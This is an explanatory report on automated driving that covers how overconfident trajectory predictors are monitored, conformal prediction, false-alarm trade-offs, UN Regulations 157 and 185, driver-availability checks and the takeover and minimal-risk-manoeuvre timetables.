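For each nearby car, a typical predictor computes a raw score for each possible manoeuvre, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. With two options, "stays in lane" and "cuts in", the probabilities depend only on the difference *d* between the scores, and the option with the higher score gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). A difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of 8 gives 99.97%. The formula doesn't measure whether the training data contained anything like the present scene, and the network has no third option for unfamiliar scenes. Training pushes the scores apart on the examples that the engineers supply, and the scores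 may be just as far apart on an unfamiliar input.

Weather can also make a dangerous scene look safe. Suppose the predictor relies on how fast the neighbouring car is drifting sideways, and spray hides the lane marking so that the measured drift is close to zero. The predictor then receives the same input as it would for a car holding its lane. Given that input, it can reasonably output a 98% probability that the car will stay in its lane, even though the true probability is much lower.

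If the detector misses the stationary van in the glare, it outputs no confidence score for the van, not even a low one, and the predictor has nothing to forecast. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes a similar pattern in forecasts, which can stay spatially plausible while their accuracy collapses and the reported uncertainty doesn't rise.

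### Checks made before the outcome is known

Engineers can correct overconfident probabilities by *calibration*. They check how often forecasts labelled 90% come true in cases the network never trained on. If only 80% do, engineers can divide all the raw scores by a constant, which moves the probabilities towards the middle. Halving a score difference of 3, for example, lowers 95% to 82%. Calibrated uncertainty is available with the forecast, before anything has gone wrong, and it works well for ambiguous cases such as a car wandering near the line. It misses changes in conditions, because the constant suits only driving that resembles the calibration data.

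Another check runs several predictors trained from different random starting values and measures how far their forecasts spread. The forecasts usually agree where training data were plentiful and often diverge elsewhere. This check warns just as early, but it does not detect errors that the predictors share. If three predictors each independently miss 2% of cut-ins in rain, all three will miss about eight cut-ins in a million. If half their misses coincide because they learned from the same mostly dry recordings, all three will miss one in a hundred. The method also takes more computing time, which Guo and Su put at more than 10 milliseconds a step, compared with less than 0.01 milliseconds for checks that use only the forecast errors.

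Different types of sensor share fewer weaknesses than copies of one network do. Sunlight doesn't interfere with radar, so a radar echo where the camera detects nothing suggests that the camera has missed an object. But radar also detects bridges and drain covers, so a car that acted on every mismatch would brake unnecessarily.

*Out-of-distribution* detectors look for unfamiliar inputs, so they examine the scene more than the system's output. One design trains a second network to compress and rebuild ordinary camera images. An unfamiliar scene, such as a snow-covered junction, comes back badly distorted, and the size of the distortion serves as the alarm signal. This method can warn before the first error, but it also flags odd but harmless sights, such as a lorry painted with a beach scene, and misses failures in scenes that look ordinary. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution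 Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that checks on single images can pass even when the forecast of other road users' movements, which the car uses to plan its path, is wrong.

*Conformal prediction* replaces the confidence score with a region that should contain the true outcome. Suppose engineers measure the errors of 999 forecasts of where a neighbouring car will be in two seconds. If the 900th smallest error is 1.8 metres, a circle of that radius around the next forecast will contain the car's true position with a probability of at least 90%. In general, the radius is the error at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *n* is the number of forecasts measured and *α* is the tolerated share of misses. The method works for any predictor because a less accurate one gets larger circles.

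The guarantee holds only if the next case comes from the same mix of driving as the 999, and it is an average over that mix. If 3% of the driving is in heavy rain, the circles could contain the true position 91% of the time in the dry and only 60% in the rain, and the overall figure would still be 90%. Engineers can calibrate separately for rain if they have enough rainy data, or have the car count how often other vehicles end up outside their circles. The expected number is ten in the last hundred, so twenty-five would suggest that something has changed.

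### Comparing forecasts with what the traffic did

That count is a simple form of the remaining check, which compares predicted paths with observed ones. The check catches bad forecasts whatever their cause, even one nobody anticipated, but only for vehicles the car is tracking. If the car fails to detect a van, it has no path to compare. The warning also comes late, because a three-second forecast can't be fully scored until three seconds have passed.

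Guo and Su's 2026 experiment shows how well the comparison can work. Their starting point is that forecast errors jump about even in normal driving. On motorways the errors are mostly small, with bursts when someone cuts in or a wave of braking runs through the traffic, and a monitor with a single fixed threshold would flag every burst. Their monitor therefore learns the normal pattern of small and large errors, including how often one follows the other. On the road, it groups the errors into blocks of 50 and measures the distance *D* between each block's pattern and the normal one. It then updates a running total *W*:

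*W* (new) = max(0, *W* (old) + *D* − *ζ*)

The allowance *ζ*, set at 0.05 in the experiment, is about the distance a normal block shows by chance, so the total stays near zero in normal driving. If a change in conditions raised *D* to 0.15, the total would climb by 0.10 a block and pass an alarm threshold of 0.25 at the third block. One odd block isn't enough to trigger the alarm, which is the main advantage over judging each moment separately.

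They tested the monitor on three sets of recorded traffic: NGSIM from American motorways, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, and ApolloScape from Beijing. To create unreliable conditions, they shifted the recorded paths by about half a metre on average and at most a metre, which raised the average forecast error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the altered cases, the false-alarm rates were as follows.

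| Recorded traffic | Guo and Su's 2026 monitor | Their 2025 monitor | A check on each moment separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (motorway) | 24% | 36% | 62% |
| nuScenes (mixed urban) | 31% | 43% | 71% |
| ApolloScape (dense urban) | 39% | 51% | 78% |

The improvement is consistent, and the motorway result is the relevant one for the commuter. But a false-alarm rate of 24% is still far too high for a monitor that triggers takeover requests by itself. The altered paths also stand in for weather. Guo and Su argue that small shifts reproduce the visible effects of snow or a failing sensor, but they didn't test the monitor on recordings made in snow.

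The warning time is harder to determine. In one comparison, the new monitor took 17.5 time steps on average to react, and the 2025 version took 26.9. A delay of 17.5 steps is under two seconds if the data have ten steps a second, and almost nine seconds if they have two. The published procedure also produces a result only at the end of each 50-step block, which seems inconsistent with an average delay of 17.5 steps unless the blocks overlap. Either way, the monitor is better at detecting that recent driving has gone badly than at protecting the car from the first missed cut-in.

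### When there is no separate forecast

Some newer systems, called *end-to-end* systems, use a single AI model for everything from perception to the driving decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN's automated-driving group in October 2026 that these systems raise concerns because people have limited insight into how they reach decisions. They are also harder to monitor because the model may not produce a separate traffic forecast for a monitor to score. In that case, the monitor can check only the car's planned path.

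*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors of this kind on a model that plans a path and writes out its reasoning. The main test set has 9 unsafe plans and 91 safe ones, and a harder set has 15 plans, all unsafe. The established monitors did poorly on the harder set. Hand-written rules and a check on the time gap to the vehicle ahead each flagged 4 of the 15 plans, while two versions of SelfOracle, which looks for unfamiliar inputs, flagged 1 and 2. Monitors that use a second AI model as a judge are slower, though the fastest kept up with a planner producing ten plans a second.

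These samples are small. Four detections out of 15 are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 8% to 55%, and a set with no safe plans can't yield a false-alarm rate. Even on the main set, a monitor that flagged none of the 91 safe plans could have a true false-alarm rate of 3%, which at ten plans a second would be about a thousand false flags an hour. SelfOracle's low counts are consistent, though, with the general weakness of unfamiliar-input detection, which is that an unsafe plan can arise on a familiar street.

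Measures of distance are cruder and don't depend on the design of the AI. A European Commission study, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested two of them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American dataset of everyday driving. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous 88% of the time, and the time to collision did so 83% of the time. These measures respond to danger whatever its cause, but they may respond too late for the driver to take over, even if there is still time to brake.

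### What a false-alarm rate means on the road

Detection rates are hard to judge without knowing how often the predictor is unreliable. Suppose a car drives itself for 1,000 hours (60,000 minutes), and its predictor is unreliable for 300 of those minutes. The monitor catches 95% of the unreliable minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable minutes | 285 | 15 | 300 |
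| Reliable minutes | 597 | 59,103 | 59,700 |
| All minutes | 882 | 59,118 | 60,000 |

The monitor correctly classifies 99% of reliable minutes, but there are 199 reliable minutes for every unreliable one. As a result, an alarm sounds about once every 68 minutes, and two out of three alarms are false.

If each alarm produced a takeover request, the driver's experience would probably be worse than the table suggests. Unreliable minutes tend to come together. If the 300 minutes fall into 30 spells of ten minutes, 30 requests are enough to deal with all of them. The false alarms may be scattered over the whole 1,000 hours, so up to 597 of the 627 requests would be unnecessary. A driver who takes the wheel 20 times for nothing has little reason to hurry the next time. (False alarms cluster as well, in tunnels or behind dirty lorries, which would bring the number down.)

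A less sensitive monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more unreliable minutes. If a higher threshold cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but catches only 80% of the unreliable minutes, false alarms fall from 597 to 60 and missed minutes rise from 15 to 60. The change avoids 537 false alarms and adds 45 missed minutes, so the more sensitive setting is better only if a missed minute does more than about 12 times as much harm as a false alarm.

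Combining monitors helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent monitors, each as accurate as the original, would together catch 299 of the 300 minutes if the car reacted to either, with about 1,190 false alarms. If the car reacted only when both triggered, it would catch 271, with about six false alarms. Real monitors aren't independent, though. A rain sensor and a check on the forecasts may both react to the same harmless spray, so requiring both would still produce more than six false alarms.

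The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the car responds. Slowing down a little and leaving a larger gap delays the driver by a few seconds. A manufacturer can therefore use a sensitive threshold for these precautions and a stricter one for takeover requests, provided that the car drives safely enough while it waits for stronger evidence.

The 1% false-alarm rate in the example is optimistic compared with Guo and Su's motorway result. At their rates, a monitor that caught 95% of the unreliable minutes would also flag 24% of the others, raising more than 14,000 false alarms in 1,000 hours, or about one every four minutes. The comparison is rough because their rates don't refer to minutes of driving, but it shows why a monitor of this quality is better suited to adjusting speed than to asking the driver to take over.

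### Failures that nobody is assigned to notice

Silent failures can occur during the 15 unflagged minutes. Most of these minutes will pass without incident, because an unreliable predictor is still right most of the time and other cars don't cut in every minute. When the predictor fails, what happens next depends on the SAE level.

If the monitor misses a problem at Level 3, the system issues no takeover request, and nobody in the car is responsible for noticing the problem. The monitor is a useful extra at Level 2, because the United Nations rules rely on the driver to cover conditions that the system doesn't recognise.

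The same predictor can therefore be acceptable at one level and unacceptable at the other. If a supervising driver would have caught 60% of its dangerous errors, 2.5 times as many go uncaught without her supervision. The 60% is only illustrative, and supervising drivers may not catch that many in practice.

Even if nobody has noticed that the predictor is unreliable, Regulation No. 157 still requires the car to perform an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent, with full braking if necessary. The car has to detect the obstacle to do this, and emergency braking that relies on the same dazzled camera will miss the same van. A second kind of sensor would therefore help more here than a better estimate of the camera's confidence.

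### What the UN rules require the car to detect

Regulation No. 157 requires the system to recognise all situations in which it needs to hand control back to the driver. The driver can switch the feature on only if environmental conditions allow it to operate, and if conditions stop allowing it, the system must generally request a takeover immediately. The system's self-checks must also look for failures and confirm its performance "at all times".

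On its face, the "all situations" requirement includes a predictor that has become unreliable in spray. In practice, the manufacturer declares in its approval documents which types of situation lead to a takeover request, and it can't list weaknesses it hasn't found. The regulation's definition of a failure doesn't help much either, because its examples are a dead sensor and the loss of data needed to calculate the car's path, and neither covers a predictor that gives a wrong answer from good data.

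The regulation requires the system to avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in, provided that car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the gap is large enough. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, that means a gap of just over a second to collision. A system that misses cut-ins in the rain may fail to do this, but the clause doesn't specify how the system should detect that it no longer meets the requirement.

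Regulation No. 185, which hasn't yet taken effect, leaves more for the manufacturer to justify. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer would then have to show why its monitor's detection and false-alarm rates are acceptable, whereas a test-based rule might have set them.

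The work on the regulation assumes that a car can detect when it leaves its ODD. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the accompanying guidance, would clarify that both of the regulation's classes of feature must aim to stop in a safe and lawful place after an ODD exit. A car can do this only if it has detected the exit. But a duty to detect exits doesn't help if the manufacturer has kept rain in the ODD, because a car whose predictor fails in the rain is still within its ODD.

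Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC addressed late detection in an October 2026 proposal, another document listed by GlobalAutoRegs. They proposed that a car with too little time to hand over should bring itself to a safe stop without starting a handover. The UN forum is due to consider the accompanying guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

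## Checking that the driver can take over

A takeover request achieves nothing if the driver is asleep, so a Level 3 car monitors its driver as well as the road. *Driver availability* means the driver is present, awake and able to respond to a request. *Driver readiness* is how well she could drive if she had to take over now, which depends partly on what she knows about the surrounding traffic. A car can check availability fairly directly with a camera and a few sensors, and UN rules require this check. Readiness is much harder to measure, and the rules barely address it until a handover has begun.

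### The checks in Regulation No. 157

Under the first driver checks in the 2023 United Nations text of the Level 3 lane-keeping rule, the system must issue a takeover request if the driver is out of the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt. These checks are inexpensive and quick, but a heavy bag can register as a driver on a simple seat sensor, and neither check shows whether the driver is awake.

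The regulation therefore also requires the system to check that the driver is available. The system must treat her as unavailable unless at least two *availability criteria* have each shown, within the last 30 seconds, that she is available. Examples are blinking, eye closure, conscious head or body movement, and use of a control that only the driver operates. Without two such signs, the system must immediately give a distinctive warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. The driver must also pass all these checks before she can switch the feature on.

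Those are outer limits. For a commuter who dozes off just after blinking and shifting in her seat, they allow the following timetable.

| Step | Time after she dozes off | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Latest start of the warning | 30 s | 833 m |
| Latest takeover request | 45 s | 1,250 m |
| Earliest minimal risk manoeuvre after that request | 55 s | 1,528 m |

The car is still driving itself while the driver naps, so her nap matters mainly if the car meets something it can't handle alone. A manufacturer can also make the system act much sooner, because the regulation lets the system classify the driver as unavailable at any time. If the system warns her after three seconds of closed eyes and issues the takeover request five seconds later, the minimal risk manoeuvre can start 18 seconds, or 500 metres, after her eyes close.

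On a plain reading of the regulation, a car could meet the requirement for two signs with one camera pointed at the driver's eyelids, because blinking and eye closure are listed as separate examples. Anything that spoiled the image would then remove both signs together, so the requirement would not protect against a single faulty measurement, which seems to be its purpose. However, the manufacturer must justify its choice and combination of criteria with documented evidence, which the technical service (the body that tests the car for the approval authority) assesses. Pressing a steering-wheel button is a more independent sign, but a driver watching a film may not touch the wheel for half an hour. A tap on the central touchscreen probably wouldn't count, because a passenger could have made it.

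It is also hard to check that the driver is conscious, because a sleeping person's head nods, and rolls when the car goes round a bend. Software that counts every head movement as a sign of consciousness will classify a sleeping driver as conscious. The software therefore has to look for movements that the car's motion doesn't explain, such as reaching for a cup.

### How the car infers that someone is awake

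Most of the signs come from a small camera on the steering column or near the instruments. Lamps beside it shine near-infrared light, which the driver can't see, so the camera also works at night. A learned component finds her face in each image and marks points on it, including the corners of her eyes and the edges of her eyelids.

A monitoring system can estimate *eye closure* by dividing the gap between the upper and lower lids by the width of the eye, so that the result doesn't change when the driver leans back. A blink closes the gap for a few tenths of a second, while a much longer closure suggests sleep. But looking down also lowers the upper lid, and a camera mounted above the driver's line of sight may then show almost none of the eye. This is a minor problem in an ordinary car, where drivers should be looking ahead, but at Level 3 a driver with a phone in her lap may look down for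 most of the trip.

Drowsiness develops gradually, so software usually estimates it from a pattern over time. A common measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of a period for which the lids cover at least 80% of the pupil. A driver who blinks 15 times a minute, with her lids nearly shut for 0.1 seconds each time, has a PERCLOS of 2.5%. If each closure lasts 0.6 seconds instead, her PERCLOS is 15%. An alarm threshold between the two would separate these cases, but people differ, and some become very sleepy with their eyes open. A one-minute average also reacts slowly when someone suddenly nods off, so the car needs a separate timer for how long the eyes stay continuously closed.

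Ordinary cars often use steering as further evidence of drowsiness, because tired drivers make fewer small corrections and more large ones. A Level 3 car can't use this evidence while it is steering itself, which is also when the driver has the least to keep her awake.

To estimate *gaze*, the software combines the angle of the head with the position of the pupils, projects a line from the eyes and finds which part of the cabin it meets. An error of three degrees moves that point by about four centimetres on a surface 75 centimetres away. The estimate gives little information about distance, so the software can mistake a glance at a phone propped against the steering wheel for a glance at the instrument display behind it.

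The system measures *posture* with a wider camera view, a depth sensor or pressure sensors in the seat. Posture matters because Regulation No. 157 requires the driver to be "in an appropriate driving position", and someone lying almost flat may be awake but unable to reach the pedals.

Much of this technology is already entering ordinary cars. The EU's rules for distraction warnings, published by the Council of the EU, require the system to monitor gaze in defined areas and to work by day and by night. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) reports that the UN forum received a draft regulation on drowsiness warnings in March 2026, and that it has adopted a regulation on distraction warnings, based on the EU rules, by 35 votes to none. A Level 3 car can use the same camera, but a driver watching a film would set off the distraction warning most of the time.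 While the system is driving, the manufacturer therefore has to replace the test of whether the driver is looking at the road with the easier test of whether she is awake.

### What the errors do

The availability clause in Regulation No. 157 sets no maximum error rate for the driver monitor. The manufacturer must prove that its monitor works, but University of Leeds researchers who reviewed Level 2 driving doubted that current monitors are reliable.

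The choice of criteria matters as much as the accuracy of each, as an invented example shows. In it, each criterion recognises an awake driver in 99% of 30-second periods and mistakes a sleeping driver for an awake one in 5%. The table compares a car that measures two criteria with a car that measures four and accepts any two, treating errors as independent and each period as a separate check.

| | Two measured, both needed | Four measured, any two enough |
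|---|---|---|
| Awake driver fails the check | 2% of periods | 0.0004% of periods |
| Resulting false warnings | About 2.4 an hour | About one in 2,100 hours |
| Sleeping driver passes the check | 0.25% of periods | 1.4% of periods |

With two criteria, a driver would get an unnecessary warning roughly every 25 minutes and might soon stop taking the warnings seriously. The extra criteria almost eliminate these warnings, but they make a sleeping driver more than five times as likely to pass the check in any given period. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by letting some signs overrule others. For example, eyes shut for five seconds should outweigh two apparent head movements. The regulation allows this because two positive signs are only the minimum it requires.

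The independence assumption is optimistic, because both eye criteria fail together when the driver turns her head or rubs her face. They also fail more often for some people than for others. Heavy eyelids, thick glasses or a very short driver can all create conditions that the monitor's training data didn't cover. Testing on the company's own engineers won't reveal many of these failures. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal for the guidance on the new UN regulation, which would clarify that test participants should reflect the people likely to use the system and shouldn't all be engineers. The proposal would also encourage manufacturers to explain, with a calculation, how they chose the number of participants.

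### When the camera can't see the driver

The driver monitor is itself a learned component that is unreliable in some conditions. Some sunglasses block or reflect the near-infrared light the camera uses, though others let it through. Glasses can also reflect the camera's lamps, covering the pupils with bright spots. Direct sun can wash out part of the image, and squinting makes the driver's eyes look half closed.

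Regulation No. 157 requires the system to warn immediately if it can monitor fewer than two criteria, as if the driver had failed the check, and the same 15-second limit applies. The regulation allows 30 seconds without signs that the driver is available, but it gives no grace period when the system loses its view of her. Read literally, the clause would require a car that measures only two criteria to warn whenever a hand blocked its view of the driver's eyes, which is another reason to measure more.

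The car should also tell the driver what is wrong. If she only hears a chime, she may press a button on the steering wheel, which gives the car one sign that she is available, and then wonder why the chime continues. A message such as "Camera blocked: remove sunglasses" tells her how to restore the second sign and avoid an unnecessary takeover. If she needs the sunglasses, she can take over, which is the right outcome when the car can't confirm that a driver is available.

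Low sun is a particular problem because it can affect the object detector and the driver monitor at the same time. For example, a car might spend 3% of its automated hours in low sun, when its detector is weak. Its driver monitor might have fewer than two usable criteria for 20% of that time and for 1% of the rest, or about 1.6% overall. Both components would then be weak for six hours in every 1,000, about 13 times the 28 minutes obtained by multiplying their overall rates.

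A takeover request for glare would then often go to a driver whose state the car can't check. The manufacturer can reduce the overlap by adding a seat sensor or a second camera at a different angle, or by starting the availability check before the car turns into the sun. It should also test the driver monitor and the road-facing sensors together in the same light, because separate tests could show a good average for each and miss the six hours when both are impaired.

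### The gaze clause in the new regulations

Regulation No. 185 and its parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, both distinguish whether the driver is available from whether the driver is "suitably engaged". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the availability provisions for a fallback user are in paragraph 6.2.2.1.6(a) of the regulation and 4.2.2.1.6(a) of the global text. The engagement clause, in paragraphs 6.2.2.3.8.1 and 4.2.2.3.8.1 respectively, includes the direction of the driver's gaze.

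An earlier draft of the gaze clause referred to gaze directed to "a driving task relevant area". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal from April 2026 to change "a" to "the" and to define the area in the accompanying guidance. The area would consist of the following zones: the windscreen, the left and right windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Under the proposed guidance, the driver may need to look at only one zone or at several, depending on the feature and the situation. GlobalAutoRegs records that the working group accepted the change and that it went into the amendments to both texts before the June vote. The guidance creates no new obligations, so a manufacturer could probably justify a different set of zones.

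The clause appears to apply only during a handover. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal under which the car would abandon the handover and stop if the user wasn't suitably engaged when time ran out. This makes sense if engagement is a condition for completing the handover. On that reading, the clause doesn't require the commuter to look at the road while the system drives, and even during the handover, a look at the right places is enough under the guidance, without a long period of attention.

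UN Regulation No. 157 already contains a similar condition, called driver attentiveness. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel ends automated driving only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive. She counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning her head mainly towards the driving task. If she uses the dedicated switch to turn the system off, the car must make sure that she has control of the steering, but the clause on that switch doesn't require a check on her gaze.

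The new clause may soon change again. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the campaign group ETSC proposed a stricter definition of "suitably engaged", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The user would have to be positioned to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the transfer. She could look between several relevant areas, presumably so that checking a mirror wouldn't count against her. A related proposal would drop the requirement that she touch the steering wheel. Hand contact is easy to measure, but a driver can hold the wheel with her seat too far back to brake hard.

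### Available but not ready

These availability checks establish little more than that the driver is receptive in SAE's sense. A driver halfway through a film passes all of them because she blinks, moves and sits upright with her belt on, but she may not know that a motorcyclist has been riding beside her for the past minute.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) treats availability and engagement as two of several dimensions of readiness. It covers Level 2 and sets no technical requirements for monitors, but the distinction is just as useful at Level 3, where a driver can be fully available while completely disengaged.

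Gaze alone doesn't show whether a driver is ready to take over. Distraction researchers use measures such as *percentage road centre*, the share of a period in which the driver looks at a small area around the road ahead. A European Commission study on distraction warnings discusses this measure. A driver who stares drowsily through the windscreen scores higher on it than one who watches a film but looks up properly at every change in the traffic, even though the second driver is probably more ready. The score also doesn't show whether a driver has noticed a particular road user, such as a motorcyclist.

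The car can still use a rough estimate of the driver's readiness to take over, provided that nothing depends on her keeping it high. If she hasn't looked up for ten minutes and rain is forecast two kilometres ahead, the car can pause her film early to give her more time to look around. It can wait longer if she has been looking up regularly. The estimate then affects when the car interrupts her, but she is still free to read. If the car instead warned her whenever her readiness fell, the manufacturer would be asking her to supervise.

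Information in the cabin can help the driver a little. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed guidance for Regulation No. 185 would have the car continuously present information that enables the user to take over, for example through ambient lighting or a change in the dashboard's colour. These cues can remind the driver that the system is driving, but she still has to look for hazards such as a motorcyclist.

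### Films, phones and paperbacks

Regulation No. 157 limits the driver's activities indirectly, through the checks on the driver and one rule about screens, rather than by listing what is permitted. Its introduction makes clear that national rules on drivers' behaviour still apply, so an activity in this table may pass the car's checks and still be illegal.

| Activity | Compatible with the car's checks? | Can the car interrupt it? |
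|---|---|---|
| Film or game on a built-in screen | Yes | Yes, and it must do so when it issues a takeover request |
| Messages or film on a hand-held phone | Yes, although looking down can resemble closed eyes | No |
| Book or laptop | Yes, unless it hides her face | No |
| Call through the car's speakers | Yes | Yes, but the screen rule doesn't cover it |
| Sleep | No | A warning may wake her |
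| Reaching into the back with the belt off | No | The car issues a takeover request at once |

The United Nations text requires built-in displays to suspend activities other than driving as soon as the system issues a takeover request or switches off. If the driver is watching a film on one of these displays, it stops distracting her and the car can show the request on the same screen. The car can't stop a film on her phone, so it has to get her attention with sound or vibration, and she then has to put the phone somewhere to free both hands. A carmaker could have the car send an alert to a paired phone, but the phone's settings might block it or the connection might drop.

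The Australian simulator study suggested that a screen's position matters too. A manufacturer can mount a built-in screen high on the dashboard, close to the driver's view of the road, but cannot control where she holds her phone.

Regulation No. 185 seems to lack an equivalent rule for now. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed one in September 2026. The proposed rule would suspend activities that the car provides or enables and that are allowed only because the system is driving. Music and navigation could continue, since drivers may use them at any time. The rule would probably apply to a film that a phone plays through the car's display, because the car enables it, but not to a film watched on the phone itself.

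A manufacturer that bans films from its built-in screen may make takeovers harder. Some drivers would look at the road instead, but others would watch a film on a phone, and the car could not stop it.

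## Handing control back to the driver

Under UN Regulation No. 157, a car that has issued a takeover request keeps driving until the driver takes over or the car has brought itself to a standstill. If the driver never responds, the car covers several hundred metres before it stops. If it issued the request because a learned component had become unreliable, it may still be relying on that component for the whole distance.

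### From the request to a standstill

The system asks the driver to take over before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, and when it detects an unplanned one, such as a cloudburst. It also asks immediately if a failure keeps it from meeting the United Nations regulation. The regulation sets the same timetable in every case. The distances below are for a car that holds 95 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

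| Time since the request | What the car must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a visible signal, with sound or vibration; picture hands on a steering wheel; suspend films on built-in screens; keep driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthen the warning and include vibration | 106 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Start the minimal risk manoeuvre, turn on the hazard lights and make the signal more urgent, for example by flashing it red | 264 m |
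| About 16.6 s | Stand still with the hazard lights on and the system off | 351 m |

The regulation gives no latest time for starting the manoeuvre, so a manufacturer can allow the driver longer than ten seconds. During those ten seconds the system may slow the car for safety but shouldn't stop it unless something is blocking the way. The system also has to operate whatever the driver needs to take over, such as the wipers, demister and lights, so she can see out when she looks up.

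The car can't withdraw a takeover request, so false alarms are more disruptive than they first appear. The request ends only when the system is off or the minimal risk manoeuvre begins. If rain triggers a request and stops three seconds later, the driver still has to take the wheel, or the car will stop on the motorway.

### Confirming that the driver has taken over

The driver can end automated driving by using the dedicated switch, by taking hold of the wheel if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, or by overriding the system through steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The switch must guard against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press.

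Braking alone does not return control to the driver. If she presses the pedal harder than the system is braking but keeps her hands off the wheel, the car follows her braking while the system keeps steering. This protects a driver who reacts to the alarm by stamping on the brake. Her steering overrides the system only if it exceeds a certain force and duration. Those thresholds depend partly on whether she is attentive, presumably so that a startled grab at the wheel doesn't count as a takeover. The system may also reduce or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision.

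Once the system is off, the car must not automatically switch to another function that keeps steering or controlling its speed, so it cannot change to Level 2 assistance by itself when it rains. The car can gradually reduce corrective steering to help the driver get used to steering again, and emergency braking stays on.

### Emergencies and severe failures

A driver can't take over in time to prevent a collision that is two seconds away. Under Regulation No. 157, a collision is imminent when the car can't avoid it by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. In the *emergency manoeuvre* that follows, the car may swerve as well as brake. It may cross a lane marking only if its sensors cover enough of the road beside and behind it and crossing is at least as safe as braking.

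Suppose a car is approaching a stationary van at 95 km/h, and the collision becomes imminent 70 metres from the van. On a dry road that allows braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 44 metres to stop, so the system has about one second to start full braking. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the car needs all 70 metres, so the system must start full braking immediately. The regulation therefore requires the system to lower its maximum speed when visibility or grip is poor.

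After an emergency manoeuvre, the system can continue driving without handing control back to the driver. The regulation requires only a visible signal to tell the driver what is happening. If the driver tries to take over during the manoeuvre, the system can delay switching off until the danger has passed.

The car may start its minimal risk manoeuvre at once and brake harder than usual after a *severe failure*, such as the loss of an essential control unit, the power supply or the brakes. The manufacturer must declare which failures it will treat as severe, and the system must still try to give the driver a safe chance to take over.

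A detector that performs poorly in glare doesn't fit this exception, because a severe failure of the driving system must be very unlikely and low sun is common. Even a sensor that stops working counts as a severe failure only if something else also affects safety. A known weakness therefore falls under the ordinary timetable, in which the car keeps driving for at least ten seconds before it may begin stopping.

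### Who has to stop the car

SAE's J3016 allows, but doesn't require, a Level 3 feature to stop the car by itself if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. UN Regulation No. 157 requires it. In effect, the UN rule adopts the design that Inagaki and Sheridan favoured, in which the system keeps control until the driver takes over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's mandatory standard also requires a Level 3 system to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond, and to be able to change lanes while doing so.

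A buyer can't tell from the label "Level 3" whether the car will stop if the driver falls asleep, but a car approved under UN Regulation No. 157 must be able to. SAE leaves the response to a burst tyre to the driver, while the UN regulation classes a sudden loss of tyre pressure as a severe vehicle failure, for which the car may begin stopping immediately.

It is less clear how good the stop has to be. In a 2022 analysis, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society found that J3016 used "minimal risk condition" ambiguously. The *attainable* condition is the best the car can reach given its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* condition is what the car ought to reach given the vehicle and surroundings, without making allowances for the driving system. According to the centre, J3016 defines the term in the attainable sense but sometimes uses it in the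 expected sense.

The distinction matters a great deal when a learned component is weak. If there is an empty hard shoulder to the commuter's right but the car can't recognise it in low sun, the attainable condition may be a stop in the traffic lane, while the expected condition is still a stop on the hard shoulder. On the attainable reading, a car with worse perception has to achieve less. Regulation No. 157 comes close to that reading, because it requires the stopping place that reduces risk most "under the given circumstances" and lists system failures among those circumstances.

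### Regulation No. 185 and the "mitigated risk condition"

Regulation No. 185 uses the term *mitigated risk condition* for the state the car reaches when it can't or shouldn't continue. An annex table in the draft still used the older term "minimal risk manoeuvre" until May 2026, when an amendment replaced it with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

"Mitigated" is a weaker term than "minimal", which seems fair, since a car stopped in a motorway lane is not at the lowest possible risk. The British Standards Institution similarly weakened its own definition in *Minimal risk condition* (2020). In January 2020 it defined the condition as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June the definition was a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk.

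The new regulation specifies when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how, according to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the guidance, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. It could stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and what the system can do. Some of these options require much more driving than others. If the car's perception is failing in heavy rain, driving to a parking space could mean relying on the same weak component for several more minutes.

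The regulation also distinguishes features that rely on a fallback user from those that don't. In April 2026, SAE objected to draft guidance suggesting that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal days later recommended omitting another explanation of how the two classes would differ, because the drafting group hadn't fully explored the matter.

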